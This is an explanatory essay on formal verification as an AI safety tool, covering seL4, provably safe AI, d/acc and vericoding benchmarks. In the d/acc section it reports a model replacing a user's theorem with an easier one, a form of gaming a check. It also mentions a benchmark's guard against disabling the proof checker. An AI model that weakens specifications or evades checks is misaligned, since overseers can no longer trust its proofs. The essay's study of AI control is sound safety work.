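# Formal verification in AI safety: provable guarantees, d/acc and guaranteed safe AI

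## What formal verification proves and what it leaves out

Formal verification means proving mathematically, in a form a computer can check, that a program or system meets a stated requirement in every case its mathematical model covers. Academic work on it began in the 1960s. Chip designers have relied on it since the 1980s, but Melinte (2024), in *Formal Verification*, complains that most software engineers do not know it exists. Since 2023, advocates have also proposed it in debates about artificial intelligence as a defence against AI-driven hacking, a way to keep artificial general intelligence under control, and one part of a wider framework called guaranteed safe AI. How much those proposals can deliver depends on what a proof about a machine establishes. A very small program can illustrate most of this.

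### A withdrawal function and its proof

Suppose a bank's software contains this function:

```
withdraw(balance, amount):
    if amount ≤ balance:  return balance − amount
    otherwise:            return balance
```

Suppose a function subtracts an amount from a balance if the amount does not exceed the balance, and otherwise changes nothing. A tester might try subtracting 30, 100 and 101 from a balance of 100, and the function would handle all three correctly. But if both inputs are 64-bit integers, there are 2^128 possible pairs, about 3.4 × 10^38, and a computer trying a billion of them every second would need roughly 10^22 years. Testers therefore try only a sample of the pairs, which can reveal a bug but cannot show that there are none.

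A proof starts from a specification, which is the requirement written in a formal language. For the bank, it might be: for every balance b and every amount a, if b ≥ 0 then withdraw(b, a) ≥ 0. The proof has two cases, one for each branch of the program. If a ≤ b, the function returns b − a, and subtracting a from both sides of the condition gives 0 ≤ b − a. If a > b, the function returns b, which is non-negative by assumption. Every pair of integers falls into one of these cases, so a non-negative balance never becomes negative.

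A formal proof of correctness is a claim about both the program and its specification. *Formal Verification, Casually Explained* (2018) explains that a program is correct or incorrect only relative to a list of things somebody wants it to do.

People make mistakes in proofs, so they write them in a language such as Lean or Isabelle and run them through a proof checker, a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Finding the proof is the hard part, because it means choosing at each step which cases to split, which earlier result to apply and which intermediate claim to aim for, and most choices lead nowhere. The checker only compares each step of the finished proof with the rules, so the amount of work it does depends on that proof and not on the failed attempts before it.

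Checking a formal proof can take far less time than writing it. Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics in Lean, has 2.5 million lines, which mathematicians wrote over years. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one checker can verify all of it in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads. Very large proofs need more powerful hardware. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes having to borrow a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, though compiling it took no mathematical insight.

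It also matters little who wrote the proof. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that writing proofs is therefore a good job for language models, since a checker rejects any invalid proof they produce. The same asymmetry between writing and checking proofs underlies proof-carrying code, which is software delivered with a proof that running it will satisfy a given specification. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) bases its proposal for safe AI on such code.

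### Two ways for a proved program to go wrong

Now a customer with a balance of 100 asks to withdraw −50. Since −50 ≤ 100, the function subtracts −50 and returns 150. The customer has gained 50 from nowhere, and the program has met its specification, because 150 is not negative. The proof contains no error. The bank asked for too little. (A function that wiped every account to zero would also satisfy the specification.)

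The repair is to ask for more. If 0 ≤ a ≤ b, the new balance must be exactly b − a, and in every other case the balance must stay as it was. The original program now fails, and anyone trying to prove it correct gets stuck at negative amounts. Adding a check fixes it:

```
withdraw(balance, amount):
    if 0 ≤ amount and amount ≤ balance:  return balance − amount
    otherwise:                           return balance
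```

The new specification may still not be the right one. For example, it doesn't restrict who may make the withdrawal. No proof can establish that a specification is right because, as Heiser (2026) explains in *seL4*, people's expectations of a system are informal, and a formal proof can only relate one formal description to another. Engineers can, however, prove further properties of the specification to see whether it behaves as they hoped.

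Some misstatements are exposed because they can't be proved. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the result that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 refutes the statement as written. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but no proof of it will pass the checker. The bank's mistake is more dangerous, because a requirement that is true but too weak passes without trouble. Something similar happens in published mathematics. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, Xena counts around 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that Lean had checked the code could easily have assumed so.

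The second gap is in the arithmetic. The two-case proof assumed mathematical integers, which have no upper limit, but a signed 64-bit integer cannot exceed 2^63 − 1. If the original function receives a balance of 100 and an amount of −2^63, the amount is below the balance, so the function subtracts it. The true answer, 2^63 + 100, does not fit. On a machine whose arithmetic wraps around, the result is −2^63 + 100, or about minus nine quintillion. The balance is now negative, which the theorem rules out only for unbounded integers.

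To fix this, the prover restates the theorem for 64-bit words and proves it again. The original program cannot pass, because the model now includes the counterexample. The program with the extra check passes because, when 0 ≤ a ≤ b, the difference lies between 0 and b, so it always fits in a word and the machine's subtraction agrees with ordinary subtraction. This one-line check removes both bugs, but a proof about unbounded integers could not have shown that it removes the second. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) took this precaution in *seL4* when they verified an operating-system kernel, the part of the system that runs with full control of the hardware. Their specification uses finite machine words, such as 32-bit integers, and rarely uses natural numbers.

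### The trusted base

A proof about 64-bit words applies to a real cash machine only if the compiler turns the subtraction into the right instruction, the processor carries it out correctly, and the memory holds the balance until it is read. Everything that must work correctly for a proof to apply to the real system is called the trusted base.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the proofs for seL4, the kernel that Klein and colleagues verified. The proofs assume that a few hundred lines of assembly code, about 1,200 lines of startup code, and the management of the processor's caches are correct. They also assume that the hardware works as modeled, that nobody has tampered with it, and that devices able to write to memory without going through the processor, as many network cards can, do not overwrite the kernel. The proof that programs cannot learn each other's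 secrets leaves out timing channels, where an attacker infers a secret from how long an operation takes. On supported configurations, the proofs no longer assume that the compiler is correct, because a separate set of tools proves that the binary code matches the C code.

More work could take some of these items off the list, but not the physical ones. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in the memory that holds the balance, and so can an attacker using Rowhammer, a technique that disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing their neighbours. Any proof about a real device relies on a description of the physical world that has to be validated by other means. For a kernel, that description can stop at the processor. Guaranteed safe AI would need a description of how an AI's actions affect the world, which its proponents call a world model.

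Tested software depends on the same hardware, and its engineers must also assume that their tests exercised every path that matters. The seL4 list of assumptions is short and explicit, so reviewers know where to look.

The proof checker is also part of the trusted base. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about number sequences, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel, the component that has to approve every proof. A week-old copy of nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted the proof, because of an unrelated bug that its developers had just fixed. The Lean team pushed a fix within an hour of receiving a minimal example.

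Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, was unimpressed with the idea of second checkers. Soundness bugs have turned up in many proof assistants, including Isabelle, but Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main one missed. Two days later, de Moura pointed to something close to such a case. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and the independent checker nanoda caught all of them.

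The software around a sound kernel can still be faulty. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, describes a fault in Lean's low-level text handling that made a nonsensical proof appear on screen marked as checked.

Lean's developers responded with a verified checker. In October 2026 Lean began to ship with con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under the supervision of the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. The proof excludes programming mistakes in the checker, but it still assumes that set theory is consistent and that the compiler and runtime work. Breitner reasoned that two compilers are unlikely to share a bug, so he had AI translate con-leche into a second programming language.

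The seL4 project advises people who doubt its proofs to question the hardware and boot assumptions first, because those are much more likely to cause problems. AI has since become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, which weakens that advice a little. But by December, Breitner (*Riemann con leche*, 2026) had not seen any AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being told to.

### What seL4 cost

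The withdrawal function needed two lines of proof, but the proof of the seL4 kernel, which Klein and colleagues finished in 2009, took 200,000 lines of Isabelle script. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. Designing and writing it took 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 20, with 9 spent on tools and libraries that others could reuse and 11 on seL4 itself. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, puts the whole effort at about 25 person-years, including documentation, and notes that the proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C. Kleppmann calculates that each line of code required 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of work.

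Invariants, conditions that every function in a program must keep true, took 80 per cent of the effort in the larger of the kernel proof's two main stages. The withdrawal proof assumed one such condition, that the balance was not negative. In a real bank, every other function that touches a balance, for fees, transfers or corrections, would have to keep that true as well. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants, many of them intertwined, and each had to hold in every possible execution of the kernel.

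They also made changes laborious. One new feature altered less than 5 per cent of the code, but verifying it again took about a person-year. Heiser says the work generally grows with the square of the specification's length, so a specification twice as long takes about four times the work. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. Even for seL4, verification lags behind new features. Proofcraft (2026), the company that now does much of the proof work, finished verifying the version for mixed-criticality real-time systems, such as those in cars, only in June 2026, and only for one processor architecture.

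Before verification of the seL4 kernel began in earnest, student projects and work on another version of the kernel had found 16 defects in the C code. Verification found another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but many could still crash the kernel or open a security hole. In more than 15 years of use since 2009, the seL4 project has recorded no functional-correctness defects in the verified code, but it has found small defects in every class of unverified code, including boot code and hardware assumptions. The project still runs hundreds of tests on each change to cover the unverified parts and to check whether the specification matches what the developers intended.

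Other successes of this kind include a C compiler and a cryptographic protocol stack. Raju and Rytarowski recount in *An introduction to Formal Verification for Software Systems* that French engineers used formal verification for the driverless Line 14 of the Paris Métro. seL4 runs in national security systems and in electric cars from the Chinese maker NIO. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2021, the US defence research agency DARPA invited attendees to break into a drone that seL4 protected, and nobody succeeded.

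Most software was never formally verified. Kleppmann guesses that a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs, and for most products the expected cost of bugs was lower than the cost of proving them absent, especially since users bear much of the cost of bugs. Regulation did little to change this. The programme of the seL4 Summit 2026 describes a deadlock in which authorities will not require an immature technology, no market forms without the requirement, and nobody invests in maturing the technology without a market. In the same programme, Martin Dehnel-Wild, chief scientist of the operating-system company Kry10, blames the field for over-promising and for tools that are painful to use. Until recently, the draft European security standard for operating systems did not mention formal verification, so the maker of a proved kernel would still have had to supply weaker evidence,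 such as a scan for memory errors. The drafters have now accepted three additions that mention it. Kleppmann's cost comparison depends on the price of a proof, which began to fall once language models could write proof scripts.

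## Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 proposal for provably safe AI

In September 2023 Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed that powerful computers should run only software that comes with a proof of safety. They reasoned that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is physically impossible. Tegmark and Omohundro thought training AI systems to follow human preferences was worthwhile but not enough, partly because anyone can download an open model and use it maliciously. They wanted safeguards that would hold even against a hostile artificial general intelligence (AGI).

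### Locks that check proofs

Their plan has three steps. First, AI systems discover useful algorithms and knowledge, mostly by training neural networks. AI then rewrites these discoveries as proof-carrying code. Finally, a global industry standard requires makers of powerful hardware and operating systems to ensure that their products run only code with a proof that it meets a specification, with stricter specifications for riskier uses.

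George Necula introduced proof-carrying code in a 1998 thesis to prove modest properties such as type safety, which stops a program from treating one kind of data as another. Tegmark and Omohundro want to prove much more, because machine learning can find proofs too complex for people. Humans would still decide on the specifications, with AI help. AI could write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker.

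Provably compliant hardware would enforce the rules. A graphics processor (GPU) of this kind could not run unproved code, even if its owner wanted it to. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to drug regulation, where a company has to satisfy the authorities before it can sell a product, except that here the chips would apply the rule automatically. The start of the process is harder to secure, because the networks that discover the algorithms also have to run somewhere, and nobody can prove much about them. The machines that train them would need their own specification, perhaps that only code with a valid proof can leave them.

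Tegmark and Omohundro propose "provable contracts" for devices that act on the world. These are rules built into secure hardware. Before a drone takes off or a DNA synthesiser starts, the hardware checks that the action complies, for example by verifying a cryptographic signature or a proof. "Provable meta-contracts" govern changes to these rules. One might require a vote before anyone can amend a contract, and the highest-level one might encode basic human values. The paper also includes Anthony Aguirre's idea for a GPU that needs a steady supply of digital tokens, which would let a regulator shut down an AI system by withholding the tokens.

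These guarantees depend on nobody opening the device and rewiring it. To detect tampering, Tegmark and Omohundro propose sensors for temperature, electromagnetic fields, acceleration and pressure, and a contract that determines when the device warns the rest of its network and when it erases its cryptographic keys. Without the keys, a thief cannot pass the device off as genuine or decrypt what it stores. A laboratory machine might also destroy dangerous materials. They acknowledge that a saboteur can trigger the erasure on purpose. They would like a proof that the sensors detect every physically possible attack, and list this as an open problem.

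Tegmark and Omohundro's main example is a bioterrorism scenario from the Center for AI Safety. Terrorists use an AGI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to make it, release it from AI-controlled drones and have social media bots spread their message. Under the proposal, the terrorists would have to get past all of the following safeguards. The design AI would not produce anything that had not been proved safe for humans. GPUs would not run uncertified programs, and chip factories would not sell GPUs without these checks. The DNA synthesiser and the drones would each need a proof of safety before operating, and the bots would fail a test of humanness.

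Some of these checks are far harder than others, though. A chip can verify a signature with well-understood mathematics, but nobody knows how to state formally, let alone prove, that a new virus-like particle is safe for humans.

### Turning networks into code

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful AI systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks, a prediction they call controversial. To them, a language model's inner workings look too messy for easy formal verification. They also think there is no need to run a neural network once it has been trained, because it is only one way of executing the algorithm it has learned, and ordinary code on the same GPUs might be just as fast. Networks are good at learning because their output changes smoothly with their parameters, so a training program can calculate which small adjustments would reduce the error. A search through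 all possible Python programs can't be guided this way.

This is easier to believe about addition than about recognising a dog, because nobody has written a good definition of a dog in terms of pixels. Tegmark (2023) offered a partial answer in *Provably Safe AI*. Most of a large language model's parameters probably store facts, so engineers could move those facts into a database and prove properties of only the much smaller algorithmic part.

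The AI could write code expressing what it knows, much as a physicist can write down how objects fall. Tegmark and Omohundro worried that only an AGI might be able to do this for most of its knowledge, and that by then it could be too late. Two years later, Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, conjectured that the share of its knowledge a network can turn into code grows with its intelligence. He noted that cats can't code, while people can write down a modest fraction of what they know. Two species are weak evidence of a trend, and the knowledge a network can't turn into code may be what made it useful.

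Still, this route has advanced quickly. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the frontier models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in formal proof. Tegmark reported that AI could write both the program and the proof for 82 per cent of a set of specifications in the verification language Dafny.

The alternative is for a second AI to inspect the network's weights and activity, work out the algorithm and rewrite it. This relies on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the process for small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update an internal state. In one network that had learned to add binary numbers, the internal states fell into four tight clusters, one for each combination of the digit to write down and the digit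 to carry. The software tabulated how each state led to the next and searched for a short formula that fitted the table. The result was the carrying method that children learn at school. The researchers then proved by hand in Dafny that the extracted program adds any binary numbers correctly, including ones absent from the training data. The proof covers only the program, which is enough if the program replaces the network.

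The method solved 32 of 62 tasks, all of which the networks performed perfectly. It failed when the internal states were too noisy, or when a network stored information as a continuous quantity, as one did when finding the most frequent number in a list.

Language models use a different architecture, the transformer. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) describes software that often recovers short, readable programs from small transformers, but only from ones trained on formal problems. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) worked with models trained on ordinary text. They had a language model write Python programs that approximate attention heads, the components that determine which words influence which. Replacing a quarter of the heads with these programs, in models of up to three billion parameters,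 raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 16 per cent or more. In one of the models, deleting those heads did about as little harm.

AI agents have also been tested on a network whose weights were written directly by an AI instead of learned through training. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), two agents translated such a network, which plays the video game Breakout, into Python. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. But because an AI had written the weights, the agents had an explicit plan to recover, and trained networks do not usually contain anything so clearly organized.

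### Proofs about the network itself

Some researchers leave the network as it is and try to prove something about it. A typical tool starts from a range of inputs, such as every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a tiny amount per pixel, and calculates the range of values that each layer can produce. If the correct label scores highest even in the worst case, the network is proven to classify all of those images correctly. However, the calculated ranges tend to widen beyond what is actually possible. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0, but a tool that treats the two x's as unrelated can show only that the answer lies between −1 and 1. Better tools keep track of such relationships or split the input range into smaller pieces, but both methods require more computation as networks grow.

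Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on the state of such tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and some of its verification problems involved changes to a single pixel. The transformer benchmark used two networks of two or three layers, with at most 76,000 parameters, which labelled only about 60 per cent of images correctly. Most of the properties concerned small ranges of inputs, and none was comparable to "never helps anyone build a weapon". Many of the tools also assume exact real numbers, while the networks run on rounded ones. The withdrawal function had the same problem with integers, but in a neural network rounding affects every layer.

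In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) proved properties of a transformer the size of the small version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, but first had to rebuild it by removing its normalisation layers, replacing the relevant attention heads with short programs and adjusting only the parameters that read those programs' output. Somani then proved that a circuit with three connections chooses correctly between a single and a double closing quotation mark on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts. For an almost identical task with brackets, a circuit had to keep all 144 attention heads to match the required answers exactly. "We must build the object we can verify," Somani concluded. This supports Tegmark and Omohundro's view that deployed systems should be designed differently, although matching quotation marks is simple enough for a programmer to do in a few lines of ordinary code.

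*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) identifies one reason why it is hard to prove things about trained networks. In tiny transformers that pick the largest of several numbers, a better understanding of how the model works allowed shorter proofs. But a proof also has to account for the small errors that no explanation covers, and these errors compound.

### Does a missing proof mean a flaw?

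In the paper's subtitle, Tegmark and Omohundro call their plan "the only path to controllable AGI". Their argument begins with Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. So if a safety property has no proof, some structure satisfies the axioms but violates the property. Since computers have a finite number of states, Tegmark and Omohundro infer that there must be a way to make the system unsafe. They add that a sufficiently powerful AGI may well find it, and that a malicious one will use it.

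For a finite machine with a complete description, the inference is correct, and it doesn't even need Gödel. List every state that the machine can reach. If they are all safe, the list is a proof, and if one is unsafe, the path to it is an attack. (With unlimited memory this fails. By Gödel's more famous incompleteness theorem, any reasonable set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some true statements about whole numbers without a proof.)

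The list may be impractically long, however. A device with one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, or about 10^2466. Often a much shorter proof exists, as it did for the withdrawal function, but nothing guarantees one. The theorem is about cases where no proof exists, and a failed search doesn't establish that. If engineers give up after a month, the system may be unsafe, they may have missed a proof, or the only proofs may be too long to write down.

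A proof also covers only the formal description of a system. If the model of a chemical plant leaves out a metal bar that keeps two valves from opening together, the prover may find a "disaster" that could never happen. It is worse for the model to leave out a real danger. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a backdoor in which a hidden capacitor charges whenever a chip executes a rare instruction, and eventually gives the attacker control. A proof about the chip's intended logic could be flawless and still not account for the capacitor.

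A system can have a flaw that nobody can feasibly find. A lock with a 128-bit key always has one in the strict sense, because a stranger could guess the key, but there are as many possible keys as there are inputs to the withdrawal function, far too many to try. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but no password system could satisfy that specification if it ruled out lucky guesses. Cryptographers instead try to show that breaking in would take an infeasible amount of computation, and their proofs usually rest on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard. The signatures in provable contracts would depend on these assumptions too.

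In the discussion under Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (2024), Omohundro agreed that any formal security claim is relative to a specified class of attackers. Even so, AI makes it easier to search for flaws, so fewer of them will stay hidden, and a proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once. This is a strong practical reason to want proofs for locks and kernels, but it does not show that every other approach to AGI must fail.

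### Why undecidability is not fatal

A different objection is that proving AI safe is mathematically impossible. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Alfonseca and colleagues applied this result to superintelligence. Take any harmless program P and write a new one:

```
run P
do something unsafe
```

The new program does something unsafe if and only if P stops. Anyone who could decide safety for all programs could therefore decide whether any given P stops, which is impossible. They also argued that a superintelligent machine might run any program.

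Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that engineers deal with particular programs and can write them to be easy to reason about. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras's theorem has a proof. The researchers added that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

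The hardware Tegmark and Omohundro propose would run a program only if it came with a valid proof. The hardware would only have to check the proof, which always takes a finite number of steps, rather than determine for itself whether the program is safe. The same rule would apply to any further program that an AI tried to launch.

The drawback is that the hardware will reject some safe programs. Suppose every safe program had a proof of its safety. Then we could find out whether any program P stops by running it while searching for a proof that the two-line program above is safe, since eventually either P would stop or the search would find a proof. No method can do this for every program, so some safe programs must lack proofs, at least when memory is unlimited. In practice, the larger loss would probably be safe programs whose proofs exist but haven't been found, and nobody knows how many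 useful AI systems would be among them.

### Hatfield-Dodds's objections

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool with about a million users that tests Python programs by searching for inputs that violate a stated property. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said that he liked formal verification and wanted it in a portfolio of safety methods, but that many papers overclaimed. He said there are gaps between the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality, and that each is hard to close.

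He began with the weights, arguing that even a small model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully, and that treating its floating-point numbers as real numbers makes the conclusions irrelevant. The 2026 competition results support his point about size. Omohundro largely agreed about transformers, but said that the plan didn't depend on proofs about them. An AI could do any computation, provided it delivered a solution and a proof that the solution met the specification. A "gatekeeper" would check the proof before letting the solution affect the world.

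Hatfield-Dodds next objected that reality is complicated and partly unknown, a point that Andrew Dickson also makes in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. If a proof is based on a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. He gave the example of a DNA synthesiser, saying that proving a sequence is safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, as well as quantum chemistry. Biologists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

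Omohundro answered that he and Tegmark had never meant a machine to work out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would approve a list, and the synthesiser would make only those sequences. This is far more feasible, but it is a weaker requirement than the 2023 paper's wording suggests. The proof would establish only that a sequence is on the list, and the sequence's safety would depend on the board's judgement. Researchers who need new sequences would have to wait for approval. Hatfield-Dodds has raised this difficulty elsewhere, challenging advocates to write a specification for a biology lab that blocks unsafe outcomes without blocking legitimate biosecurity research.

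Finally, Hatfield-Dodds considered the idea of using AI to write verified software instead of deploying general AI. He favoured writing such software but thought it could not replace work on AI safety. Explicit code would not beat machine learning at what machine learning does best, so people would keep using general AI for those tasks, with all its risks. He also thought it would not help to build AI only as a tool without goals of its own, because someone would soon ask the tool which action to take next, connect its answers to a robot and run the system in a loop.

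Omohundro's best reply is that nobody has to give up machine learning. The AI that solves the problem can be opaque, and only its actions in dangerous settings need a proof. An AI that can't supply one, he wrote in the discussion under Goldhaber and Omohundro's post, "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". Another participant thought that applying this rule to every potentially dangerous use would almost certainly be "cripplingly uncompetitive", even with a massive effort to improve verification. Omohundro's rule may be right, but it doesn't ensure that a company or country that ignored it would lose. The plan needs the global hardware standard for that, and he has conceded that this gets harder if small models on ordinary phones become capable of serious harm.

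Hatfield-Dodds also bet against one of the programme's physical projects, a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it, which Goldhaber and Omohundro had suggested. In 2024 he staked $10,000 against $1,000 that by the end of 2026 nobody would have verified such a design and made at least three of the locks. If someone does, experts will have until the end of 2027 to pick one. Other participants soon asked what counts as picking, and whether it would include using an electronic key that senses the lock's pins and adjusts its shape. The supporter of the programme who took the bet later put the chance of success below 10 per cent, because no relevant physical project had started in the previous six months.

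## d/acc and cheap verification for cyber defence, 2023 to 2026

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan depends on a global hardware standard, whereas Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, was looking for defences that people could adopt without a central authority. He called this programme d/acc in his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential, and the "acc" comes from effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants to speed up technological progress. Buterin shared much of its enthusiasm but wanted people to be choosier about what they accelerate.

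### Buterin's case for defence

Technologies differ in whether they make it easier to attack people or to protect them. When protection is easy, fewer people get hurt, and Buterin also saw a political benefit, because people who can defend themselves need a powerful protector less. He thought Switzerland's mountains were part of the reason it could leave so much power to its cantons, and contrasted them with the open Eurasian steppe. Similarly, a more secure internet would give governments less reason to invade people's privacy to catch hackers.

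Buterin's essay covers physical infrastructure, biology, cyber-defence and "info-defence". Cyber-defence deals with attacks where reasonable people easily agree on who the attacker is, such as a theft from a digital wallet. Info-defence covers cases where that is less clear, such as scams and misinformation. Buterin listed four recent improvements in computer security: trusted chips in phones, browsers that isolate the programs they run, hardened operating systems, and alternatives to passwords. The list did not include formal verification. He also discussed zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that shows a statement is true while keeping the details private, but doesn't show that the software involved is free of bugs. For example, people can use one to prove they are citizens of a country without revealing who they are.

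Two days later, in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Michael Nielsen (2023) pointed out that security is often a public good that markets undersupply, and that Buterin had left open how markets should change.

Buterin was more persuaded by the criticism that there may be no time to build these defences if superintelligent AI is only a few years away, so someone also has to slow down the dangerous work. In *d/acc: one year later* (Buterin, 2025), he suggested making people legally liable for harm done with AI and, if that was not enough, building a switch into industrial AI hardware that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Both measures would only give people more time to build the defences.

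That essay mentions formal verification briefly three times. In a story set in 2042, personal AI assistants check formal proofs that the cryptography protecting people's health data works. Buterin then says verification would make both Ethereum and society less vulnerable to cyberattacks, perhaps even those from superintelligent AI. Near the end, he lists it among the technologies making much better security possible. He also notes that writing software has become far easier, but he does not suggest that AI will make proofs easy to produce.

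### The argument of May 2026

AI models had become good at finding bugs by the time Buterin (2026) wrote *A shallow dive into formal verification*. Buterin thought this was a temporary problem for defenders, because AI can also write proofs, which can rule bugs out before an attacker starts looking. Some people had instead concluded that defenders would have to outspend attackers on AI forever, or that programmers should stop publishing their source code.

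He thought proofs were most useful where the goal is much simpler than the code. STARKs, for example, are cryptographic proofs that let one computer check that another ran a program correctly. The software that produces and checks them is very complicated, but its main security requirement is simply that if the checker accepts that program P turned input x into output y, then either P(x) = y or someone has broken the hash function the system relies on. *evm-smith* describes a smaller case, an 86-byte contract that holds people's ether (Ethereum's currency) and lets them withdraw it, with fewer features than real contracts of this kind. Its developer worked with Claude to prove in Lean that the contract always has enough ether to pay everyone back.

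Buterin also wanted to use proofs to make software faster. Programmers normally accept some loss of speed so that they can write in languages people can read. An AI could instead write the program directly in processor instructions and prove that it always gives the same result as a slower, readable version. People would review the readable version and run the fast one.

One project, evm-asm, is trying this with the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM), the program that executes Ethereum's contracts. The EVM adds 256-bit numbers, but the processor handles only 64 bits at a time, so the program splits each number into four blocks and adds them from right to left, carrying as needed. The readable requirement is that the result equals (A + B) mod 2^256, and the fast version takes 30 instructions to compute it.

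RISC-V, the processor design that evm-asm uses, does not record carries, so the program has to compute them. Adding blocks a and b gives s = (a + b) mod 2^64. If the addition does not overflow, s = a + b, which is at least b. If it does, s = a + b − 2^64, which is less than b because a is less than 2^64. So there is a carry exactly when s < b.

From the second block onwards, the program also adds the carry from the previous block, and this addition can overflow too. The two overflows can't both happen in one block, because the first leaves s no larger than 2^64 − 2, and adding 1 to that still fits. The outgoing carry is therefore 1 if either addition overflowed, and 0 otherwise. If cᵢ is the carry into block i, every block satisfies

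sᵢ + 2^64 · cᵢ₊₁ = aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ

with c₀ = 0. Multiply the equation for block i by 2^(64i) and add up all four. The carries between blocks cancel, leaving S + 2^256 · c₄ = A + B. The program discards c₄, so S is (A + B) mod 2^256, as required.

Suppose the programmer had forgotten to check for the second overflow. The mistake would matter only if two blocks added up to exactly 2^64 − 1 and a carry came in from the right. Random tests would hit this about once in 2 × 10^19 tries, but an attacker who read the code could choose such numbers immediately. A proof attempt would fail on this case, as with the withdrawal function.

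*evm.asm* is written directly in processor instructions so that nobody has to trust a compiler, but its developers still have to describe correctly what each instruction does. An earlier description of the project warned that its instruction definitions did not comply with the RISC-V specification, and told readers not to use it for anything of value. The Ethereum developer Yoichi Hirai (2026), in *Your guide to formal verification when machines write Lean proofs*, recommends languages that take only a few pages to describe, so that anyone can compare the formal definitions with what they know. Buterin adds that ten versions of the EVM could be provably equivalent and still share a fatal flaw, though he considers this much less likely than a flaw in one of today's versions.

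People no longer have to write the proofs. zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development* describes a developer in a café who approves AI-written Lean proofs on a phone and produces 200 to 600 code changes a day. Buterin says an AI can work unsupervised for hours because the checker rejects bad proofs, but that someone has to read the final theorem. Leanstral, a model he ran on his own laptop, once replaced his theorem statement with an easier one. Such a model runs slowly on a laptop, but being able to run it locally suits d/acc's aim of decentralisation.

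Buterin expects AI to produce a great deal of sloppy code, which can run in sandboxes with as few permissions as possible. He would reserve formal proof for a small "secure core" that controls the sandboxes and protects people's money and data when something inside them fails. This core would include operating-system kernels, Ethereum and some hardware. The seL4 kernel already does this job in a few systems, but its proof took about 20 person-years, so the plan depends on AI producing such proofs with much less human labour.

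### How cheap proofs have become

*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), by Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues including Tegmark, measured how well AI could write both a program and a proof that the program meets a given formal specification. This task is called vericoding, in contrast to "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and an AI writes it.

The researchers collected 12,504 specifications from verification benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical software. One is for a function that adds two numbers written as lists of binary digits. The model fills in the missing code and proof, and a script checks for cheating, such as a command that switches off the proof checker. If the proof fails, the model is given the error messages and tries again, usually for up to five attempts in total.

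| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Rust, with the Verus verifier | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

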